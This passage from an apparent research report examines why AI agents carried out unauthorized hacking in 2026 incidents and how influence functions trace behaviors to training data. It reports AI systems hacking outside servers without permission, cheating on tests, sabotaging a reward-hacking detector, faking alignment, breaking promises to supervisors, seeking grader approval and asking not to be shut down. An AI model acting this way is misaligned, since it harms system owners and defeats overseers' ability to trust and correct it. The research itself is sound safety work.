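Outsiders usually see only the finished model's scores. One suspicious sign would be hacking skill higher than the model's general ability would predict. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. But that trend tracks security scores over time, and Mythos Preview was also ahead of schedule in general ability. By Anthropic's own index of general capability, the company's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as in the period before, depending on where the two periods are divided. A better test would compare Mythos Preview's hacking with what we would expect from a model of its general ability, regardless of release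 date.

If it does, general improvement could still be the reason. Li and colleagues note that a complex exploit can require up to five steps that depend on one another. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, so that it completes all five with probability p⁵. If better reasoning and coding raise p from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of complete exploits rises from

0.5⁵ ≈ 3% to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

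The model's reliability at each step less than doubles, but it becomes about 19 times as likely to finish the exploit. A test that counts only finished exploits would therefore show a large jump in hacking ability, while a test of general programming would show steady progress.

Mythos Preview's results provide some evidence of this pattern. Carlini and colleagues tested models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, and Mythos Preview caused 595, just over twice as many. Opus 4.6 never reached the top tier, while Mythos Preview reached it ten times. But training aimed at exploits would probably produce the same pattern, because it would help most with the later steps.

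An uneven profile might seem more informative than a high score. Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but is far behind at exploiting them, even though Anthropic reports that the two are comparable on many tests of general ability. If general ability were all that mattered, they should exploit flaws about equally well. So the gap is real evidence that something more specific separates them, and training on exploitation is an obvious candidate. (The April statement covers Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5.)

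The gap could also have other causes. Mythos 5 may have had more practice with the low-level programming that exploits require, or may be better at carrying out a long series of steps. Anthropic may also have reduced the weaker model's abilities. ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training. If a developer does this, a low exploitation score no longer shows how well a model would hack without security training, and comparing it with a stronger model exaggerates the effect of whatever training the stronger model received.

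Uneven performance across types of CTF has the same problem. In the unix-ctf experiment, the version trained with reinforcement learning alone went from solving 1 to solving 6 of the 15 forensics challenges in InterCode-CTF. These challenges involve recovering hidden information from files and records. The researchers had taught the model to use Unix tools, but an outsider might conclude that they had trained it on forensics competitions.

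Profiles also depend on how much people search for vulnerabilities. After Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that much of this increase could come from more searching rather than a better ability to find flaws, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model is a clear advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but not clearly one in finding them.

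The timing of a gain can also narrow down its cause a little. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview, which outside testers had access to, was very close to GPT-5.5 in security skill, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. If the early version had already finished pretraining, which seems likely for a model ready for outside tests, security text in pretraining cannot by itself explain the difference, and later training must have added the skill or made it easier to use. That training could have been security practice or more general work on coding and long tasks.

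Familiarity with competition conventions is easier to spot. A model might try the usual hiding places for a flag before it has looked at the system, or guess the flag's format. But it could have picked up these habits from write-ups, CTF environments, another model's records, or a Unix exercise in CTF form. A lack of special skill at competitions doesn't settle the question either. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on CTFs and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. This might suggest that competition practice was not the main source of the model's progress, but some CTF benchmarks have no room left for improvement. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, another set of competition tasks, in all ten trials of each.

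Carlini and colleagues point out that a model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about, such as the 27-year-old one that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD. Finding such flaws is therefore a much better test of skill than solving old competition tasks, but it reveals little about where the skill came from. The OpenBSD flaw combined a missing check with an arithmetic overflow, both familiar kinds of mistake that a model could have learned to look for from vulnerability reports, security practice or ordinary debugging.

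Several weak signs together can be stronger evidence than one, but they add less than they appear to if they share a cause. Suppose an outsider initially considers security practice and purely general training equally likely, and each of three signs has an 80% chance of appearing after security practice and a 50% chance without it. One sign raises the probability of security practice to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. Three independent signs would raise it to about 80%. But an above-trend exploitation score, a gap between exploiting and finding flaws, and a late jump in skill could all come from the same improvement in low-level programming. If they always appear together, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 62%.

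## Can training on other tasks make a model willing to hack?

Skill explains how an agent gets into a server, but not why it tries without authorization. Training on hacking tasks is the most obvious possible cause, but since 2025 researchers have found that training on something quite different can also make a model more willing to misbehave. In the best-known form, called emergent misalignment, training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated matters. This is emergent in the narrow sense, because nothing in the training rewards or demonstrates the wider misconduct.

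### From insecure code to sabotage

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the original experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

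Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so the effect did not come from training on code in general. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not change either if the user in the training data had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. The original data differed in that the assistant inserted the flaws without telling the user, who expected working code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

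The model plausibly learned both a habit of writing bad code and something more general about what kind of assistant to be. Researchers have since linked the general change to particular features inside such networks. But no developer would train a product on thousands of deliberately sabotaged answers, so the experiment did not show whether ordinary training could have the same effect.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, came much closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that allowed such cheating. For example, the model could end a program early so that its tests appeared to pass. The model learned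 to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and fake good behavior, though no task had rewarded either. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

Chat-style safety training restored good behavior in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Hacking incidents happen during agentic work, so good behavior in chats is weak evidence about whether a model has this problem.

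When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It probably works because reward strengthens whatever the model is doing when it earns the reward. Cheating without permission involves going against what the task's designers wanted, so reward strengthens that too, but permission makes the same cheating a way of following instructions.

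### Safety training against later rewards

Developers normally also train a model to avoid harm, and this training might hold up even when other rewards encourage harmful behavior. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that Anthropic's experiment is hard for others to check because it used closed models and disclosed few training details. They ran their own experiment on 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

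In each of their three environments, another AI model played the user and rated how satisfying the reply was. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that pleased them now and harmed them later. The other half had better judgment. Each model trained on 600 prompts, with five replies to each. A separate AI judge scored the replies for harm, and the researchers measured how much worse the model treated gameable users than the rest. They then compared this gap with the size of the model, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1:

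| Environment | Harmful way to earn a high rating | Correlation of model size with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encouraging a client's existing problem, such as substance abuse | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Encouraging a harmful habit the user has not yet started | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the first environment and more harmful in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlations approached those of Therapy Talk only after they also described the user as vulnerable in the prompt and removed differences in the users' writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at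 noticing and exploiting a user's desire for approval.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared chat models with models that had only been through pretraining in just one of their three environments, Therapy Talk. Two pretrained-only models of about 7 billion weights became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. The researchers credit safety training for the difference. That is reasonable, but chat models also learn to follow instructions, which could help them respond to the therapist's role. The study therefore found that the effect of model size reverses direction, but it is less clear whether safety training itself ever increases harm.

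The researchers explain the protection by how reinforcement learning works. A model that learns only from its own attempts cannot be rewarded for something it never tries, so safety training helps by making harmful replies too rare to be rewarded. Yet the models' behavior before reinforcement learning did not predict their behavior afterward. Three models in one family all started with a gap of zero and ended with very different gaps. The samples may have been too small to show differences between the starting models. The researchers collected 100 replies from each one, and a harmful strategy that appears in 1% of replies has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of not appearing in a sample that size.

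Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried a stronger protection, character training, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on a constitution of five rules, including ones against causing harm and gaming an evaluation. The training used documents about the rules, example answers and rewards from a judge. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

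In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Without character training, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Character-trained models reached 60% in that time and had about caught up by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding good conduct on some of the other prompts, the models still reached 65%. The rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay, because a model whose constitution left out that rule learned about as slowly.

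The other experiment is closer to the 2026 incidents. The researchers trained models on coding tasks that allowed cheating, then gave them new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. Without character training, the rate of cheating on one set of these new tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in conversations where models were rewarded for respecting the constitution, including its rule against gaming a measure, didn't reduce the cheating. Apparently, a model can give good answers about a principle in conversation while learning to violate it on tasks.

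The character training still had some effect on text tasks that looked unlike the coding environments, where the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model. None of the models developed the extreme, general misalignment seen in the insecure-code experiment. This is an important counterexample to Anthropic's result because it shows that learning to cheat doesn't always lead to wider misconduct. The two studies don't contradict each other, though, since Khursheed and colleagues used a much smaller model and changed fewer of its weights.

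In 92% of the cases where the character-trained models gave harmful answers to the math-style requests, their reasoning included a claim that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. This closely resembles how Claude Mythos 5 interpreted evidence of a real system as part of a simulation. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards working against a model's trained character could be one factor in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI incidents. This mechanism is plausible, but the 92% figure comes from harmful requests rather than hacking, and the researchers designed the rewards to clash with the rules. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5's training contained the same kind of clash.

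### Learning what the grader wants

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to learn about the scorer. This could come from a general habit of working out what earns a high score, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

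*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a method for telling whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one kind of behavior and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

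Both parts of this design are necessary. If a prompt stated what the grader would reward, a capable model might recognize a test. If the documents covered only the grader, a model might infer that users wanted the same thing and change its behavior to help them. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three.

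They then applied it to checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different moments in training, from a run that produced OpenAI's o3 without any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
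|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint was very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a test with such a grader would have made it seem safer than the early one. Across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, later checkpoints also followed the grader's criteria more on average, though the size of the trend varied a lot between evaluations.

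Training gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model, to cheat raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This makes reward-seeking a good candidate for how cheating on one kind of task could carry over to others. Højmark and colleagues also note that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model using one of its standard harnesses. No comparable public measurement exists for the other model, which is internal to OpenAI.

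The trend may not hold for all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have been too different from o3's to produce the habit. But Olmo 3 is one of the few models on which outsiders can make this comparison, because its developer has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

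### Why varied training might spread the habit

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even if the scorer never checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in the share of attempts that have a trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the attempt's reward, w̄ is the average reward, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and high rewards tend to occur together.

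Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and begins 20 of them by looking for the grading script. Of those 20 attempts, 12 succeed, compared with 32 of the other 80. If training keeps only successful attempts, the share that began by looking for the script rises from 20% to 12/44, or about 27%. The equation gives the same increase, 0.032 / 0.44 ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points. This could happen even if the tasks had nothing to do with security and the scorer checked only the finished code.

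How fast a habit spreads depends on how common it already is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to predict how reinforcement learning would change its behavior. In their formula, the logarithm of a behavior's weight grows in each batch of training by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If π is zero, the behavior gains nothing, however well it would pay. If it is 1%, the behavior spreads slowly at first and then faster. The developers found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative, but that they could predict the outcome better by also using its advantage under the reward. This may be why Eshuijs and colleagues could not predict much from their models' starting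 behavior alone.

The variety of training tasks matters too. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The intuition, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that training reinforces a widely applicable way of thinking more often than one that works on only a few tasks.

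In an invented example, a model can earn extra reward through a trick that works in only one environment or through the general habit of finding out what the grader checks. Relative to solving tasks honestly, the trick starts with a weight of 1/100 and the habit with a weight of 1/100,000. Each batch in which a strategy earns extra reward multiplies its weight by 1.01, and the developer can run 1,000 batches.

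If all the batches come from one environment, both strategies grow about 21,000-fold, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common as the general habit. If the developer spreads the batches over 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick grows over only ten batches and its weight barely changes, at about 0.011. The general habit still grows over all 1,000 and reaches about 0.21, which makes it 19 times as common as any one trick, even though the individual tasks are no worse. With these numbers, four environments are enough for the general habit to overtake each trick.

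*Physics of RL*, an essay built around an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before reward-seeking takes over. If initial frequency and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where it takes over is roughly a straight line.

Solving tasks honestly also works in every environment, which weakens these arguments. Variety should favor honest solutions over narrow tricks just as much as it favors reward-seeking, which has an advantage only where graders reward something the designers did not want. Højmark and colleagues are less optimistic about adding tasks as a remedy, because a skilled reward-seeker scores as well as an honest model wherever the graders are right. So variety alone won't remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it, but developers should be able to weaken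 the pressure that spreads it by fixing their graders.

### Searching the training data for a cause

These experiments show that training can cause misconduct that doesn't resemble the training tasks, which limits what an investigator can learn from a list of those tasks. They don't show that unrelated training caused the 2026 incidents, because none of them measured unauthorized attacks on outside systems.

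Even if an auditor finds no hacking in a developer's training environments, faulty programming tasks could still have made the model willing to hack. OpenAI reviewed its own training and found that it had rewarded workarounds. Pretraining could also be the cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI systems can make a model more or less aligned, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it.

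The data could also look clean because the harmful behavior came from a different model. Developers often train cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, warns that unwanted traits might pass to the new model even after a developer removes the visibly bad outputs. The traits could also appear in one model but not in another trained on the same material. An auditor who read every example might then find nothing wrong.

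If the auditor finds thousands of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) in the training data, those tasks probably made the model better at hacking, but they may have done little to make it more willing to attack systems without permission. In a CTF, someone asks the model to break into a system built for practice. That is closer to writing insecure code for a security class, or to the cheating that Anthropic's prompt permitted, than to using a forbidden workaround that earns full reward. If permission matters as much as those experiments suggest, a programming task that rewards forbidden workarounds could encourage unauthorized hacking more than a CTF solved within the rules. None of these studies compared the two directly, and an agent that used a shortcut to capture a flag may also have broken the exercise's rules.

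Telling a model that hacking is allowed also has limits. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted generalization. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jose and Stastny in which documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to hack. A general statement elsewhere in the training data that security exercises are authorized may therefore not be enough, and the permission may have to come with the task itself.

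The instructions are therefore as important to an investigator as the model's attempts and scores. In the insecure-code experiment, the harmful and harmless training sets contained the same answers, and only the users' requests differed. Someone who received only the answers could not have told which set would produce a misaligned model.

Even when training data has a clear fault, researchers need a comparison before they can call it the cause of a model's behavior. Khursheed and colleagues found that one of their character-trained models lied more often after training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. But lying also increased after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that they had not made easy to cheat on. Without the second run, the rewards for cheating would have seemed to explain the increase.

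Leaving things out of training can also make a model more willing to hack. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that reward beneficial traits improved behavior well beyond the areas it covered. If good conduct spreads this way, a developer could make a model more willing to hack by removing some exercises in honesty or caution, without adding any bad tasks. An auditor who examined only the remaining data would find no example that caused the change.

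## Can influence functions trace a behavior to training examples?

Finding text about hacking in the training data doesn't show that it affected the model. Ablation tests this directly by retraining the model without the text, but repeating that for each of millions of examples would take far too much compute. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model, without retraining. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Influence functions are the best-known form of training data attribution, which means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a behavior.

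### Deriving the estimate

The derivation starts with the loss, L(z, θ), which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts a training example z. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text.

Training looks for the optimum θ*, the weights that minimize the average loss over all N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)].

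To find the effect of one example, z_m, we change its weight slightly by adding ε · L(z_m, θ) to J(θ), where ε is a small positive or negative number. Setting ε to 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy of the example, and setting ε to −1/N is equivalent to removing it. The change in weight moves the optimum by Δθ, which depends on a gradient and a Hessian.

The gradient ∇L(z_m, θ*) is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss on z_m rises as that weight increases, and so how strongly the example pulls on it. The Hessian, H, is a table of the second derivatives of J, which give how fast the gradient of J changes as the weights move, and so how sharply the loss on the training data as a whole rises as they move away from θ*.

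At the original optimum, the gradient of J is zero, because no small change to the weights would improve the average loss. After a small move Δθ, it is approximately HΔθ. At the new optimum, this has to cancel the extra pull from z_m:

HΔθ + ε ∇L(z_m, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, which undoes multiplication by H.

An investigator cares about what the model does rather than about its weights. So the last step is to choose an output f(θ), such as the logarithm of the probability that the model writes a particular harmful command. Its gradient ∇f lists how fast f rises with each weight. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of Δθ and adding the products (the raised T stands for this operation) gives the change in the output:

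Δf ≈ −ε ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).

The influence of z_m on f is this expression without the ε. If the influence is positive, giving the example more weight would make the command more likely.

### A point with too much leverage

The approximation can fail badly even for a model with one weight. Take the model y = θx and fit it to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 6), using half the squared error as the loss. The best fit is

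θ* = (1·1 + 1·1 + 2·6) / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 14/6 ≈ 2.33.

Now suppose we want to know how much the third point matters. The model predicts 4.67 there instead of 6, so the gradient of that point's loss is −2 × (6 − 4.67) ≈ −2.67. The Hessian is the average of x² over the three points, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Removing the point means setting ε to −1/3, so

Δθ ≈ −(−1/3) × (1/2) × (−2.67) ≈ −0.44,

and the estimate for the new weight is 2.33 − 0.44 = 1.89. But if we actually remove the point and refit, two copies of (1, 1) remain and the weight is exactly 1.00.

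The estimated change has the right direction but only a third of the right size. This is because the third point both pulls θ upward and supplies most of the resistance to moving it, and the influence formula removes the pull but leaves the resistance in the Hessian. The point contributes 4 of the 6 units in the sum of x², a share that statisticians call its leverage. In this model, the estimated change always equals the true change multiplied by one minus the leverage, here 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. The estimate is closer for either of the (1, 1) points, which have a leverage of only 1/6. When one of them is removed, the formula gives θ = 2.56 and refitting gives 2.60.

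This failure should matter less in pretraining, because a single document among billions normally has little leverage. It matters more when the fine-tuning set is small, or when an investigator wants to know the effect of removing thousands of similar tasks at once, which is the more likely question after a hacking incident.

### From one weight to 52 billion

The formula is hard to apply to language models for two further reasons. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Developers also stop training before the model reaches an optimum, and a large network may not have a single optimum, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse.

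Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the formula to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights by approximating the Hessian. The largest network in earlier work had 300 million. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, and its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces these with two tables that have 17 million entries in total. One table describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A correction then rescales the result using variances measured on real gradients. The approximation assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs, and more data will not remove the resulting error.

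To handle unfinished training, they replaced the Hessian with a simpler version and added a small constant, called damping, to guarantee that an inverse exists.

Even if the Hessian takes little compute, finding the most influential text in the whole pretraining corpus requires a gradient for every passage. Calculating those gradients would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and would have to be repeated for each new question. Grosse and colleagues used two shortcuts. One was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question. The other was to compress the gradients for many questions and compare them all with each passage at the same time, which let them scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages.

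In one case, an AI assistant had asked not to be shut down. For the model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's answer but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew. Grosse and colleagues concluded that this sort of role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. An investigator of a hacking incident would want this kind of result, but they studied pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave the answer. At most, the result explains how a model became able to give such an answer, not why later training didn't remove it.

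### Checking estimates against retrained models

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a quantity called the proximal Bregman response, rather than by removing passages and retraining. This quantity describes how the finished model changes when it is adjusted to fit one example better, with a penalty for changing its weights or its other predictions. The EK-FAC estimates correlated well with it, about as well as those from a much slower standard method. This is good evidence that the approximation computes what its designers intended, but weaker evidence about how a model would have turned out if the example had never been in its training data.

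The most common way to run the missing check is to retrain a model on many random subsets of the data. Researchers predict each new model's loss on a test question by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The correlation between the predicted and actual losses is called the linear datamodeling score, which would be 1 for a perfect predictor and about 0 for a useless one. Researchers can also delete the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

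Both take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining, even though its training sets had at most about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Deleting the most influential sentences lowered the models' performance more than deleting random ones, although the influential sentences didn't contain the grammatical pattern being tested.

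The most thorough check on pretraining data is by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one on all the text and the other on the same text without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences were very likely responsible for the right answer. They then ranked about 5 million sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set. With the largest training sets, the best influence method did as follows:

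| What the model had learned | Top-ten sentences from the removed set |
|---|---|
| To write "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| To match "himself" or "herself" to the right person | 30% |
| Facts such as a country's capital | up to 35% |

These figures are far above chance for patterns that are rare in ordinary text, but they would be weak evidence that a particular document caused a behavior. Some results that look wrong may be correct, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

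Keyword search also performed well. It found the right sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time and tied with the best influence method on word order in questions, though it did worse in the other cases. An investigator should therefore run a keyword search first, and be suspicious of a compute-intensive method that only finds the same documents.

### Projections, sampling and subsets

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation that attribution requires. One approach is gradient projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix, often a random one, to turn billions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand. Gradients that point in similar directions usually still do after projection, so a computer can store the short versions and compare them quickly. Projection loses some detail, and some projection methods also drop the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues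 found that the method without any Hessian correction was consistently the weakest of the three they tested.

Another approach avoids inverting the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, make many small random changes to the finished model's weights, with a pull that keeps the weights near their original values. They then check which losses rise and fall together. If w stands for the changed weights, the influence of z_m on an output f is

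−Cov(L(z_m, w), f(w)),

where Cov is the covariance. When the changes that improve the model's prediction of a training example also tend to make a harmful command more likely, the example gets a high score. The method works for any type of network and doesn't require training to have finished. It doesn't remove the leverage problem, however. For the three points above, it still gives about 1.89.

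Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining small image classifiers. It predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. On the largest language models they timed, which had billions of weights, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small batch of questions. Retraining those models would have taken too much compute, so this comparison covers only speed. The only language model for which they report a retraining check had 14 million weights, and EK-FAC was more accurate on it.

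*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of groups of training examples instead of single ones. If only one of eight examples matters, three overlapping groups of four are enough to identify it, because each example can belong to a different combination of groups. STRIDE applies this idea to about 11.4 million examples and 1,000 groups. It estimates w in the equation y ≈ Mw, where y lists the measured effect of each group on a test question, M records which examples are in which group, and w lists the unknown influence of each example. Many values of w would fit because there are far more unknowns than measurements, so the method looks for one in which most influences are zero.

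Measuring the effect of a group would normally require retraining. STRIDE instead leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small add-on for each group. The add-on shifts the model's internal activity so that it predicts that group's text better, while leaving its predictions for other text roughly unchanged. This is an imitation of training on the group, and its accuracy needs checking. Dagli and colleagues did this with linear datamodeling scores, using models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. For the largest model, the comparison included these methods:

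| Method | What it compares | Score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Distinctive words | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE | Text embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGRA | Projected gradients | 0.114 | 52.3 (estimated) |
| STRIDE | Imitated training on groups | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE had the best score, but its correlation of 0.167 is weak. AirRep, the most accurate earlier method, was impractical to run to completion at this size, and STRIDE was about 12 times as fast as AirRep would have been. GTE doesn't use the model whose behavior it is supposed to explain, yet it did better than the gradient method in less than a tenth of the time. AirRep beat STRIDE on two of four fine-tuning datasets.

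### Scoring examples against a whole behavior

The usual influence function formula starts from one specific output, such as a particular command. But an investigator who wants to know why a model ignores restrictions is interested in many possible commands, and a search that starts from one of them may find training text that shares only its vocabulary.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the specific output with a direction inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Concept Influence sets the output to f(θ) = v · a(x, θ), where a(x, θ) are the activations for a test input x, and leaves the rest of the influence formula unchanged. A high score means a training example makes the model represent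 the trait more strongly.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code, bad medical advice and math with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed those at the top, retrained the model and had another model judge how "evil" or sycophantic its answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. A model trained on all the insecure-code data had an evil score near 1%, while one trained only on the most influential examples scored roughly ten times as high. Retraining is a causal check, and it showed that the ranking separated more harmful examples from less harmful ones.

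It is no faster than an ordinary influence function, though. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for the ordinary method, and neither figure includes preparing the Hessian. At that rate, scoring 10 million examples on the same hardware would take over four months. A shortcut that measures only how far an example's own activations point along v took 57 seconds, which would reduce the four months to about a week. The shortcut worked well when the training data resembled the behavior under study, but when the data was math with mistakes, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This failure matters because the most puzzling hacking incidents would be those caused by training that looked nothing like hacking.

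The investigator also has to choose a direction that represents the behavior in question. A direction found by comparing text about hacking with other text might represent the topic of hacking rather than willingness to act without permission. The scores would then point to security lessons, whether or not those lessons contributed to the model's behavior.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, go a step further and build a small, readable model of how the large one decides. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model, refuses a request. First, they selected 75 internal features, patterns of activity with rough labels such as "violent scene requests". They then fitted a weighted sum of these features to the logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". The weights in this sum are

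W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

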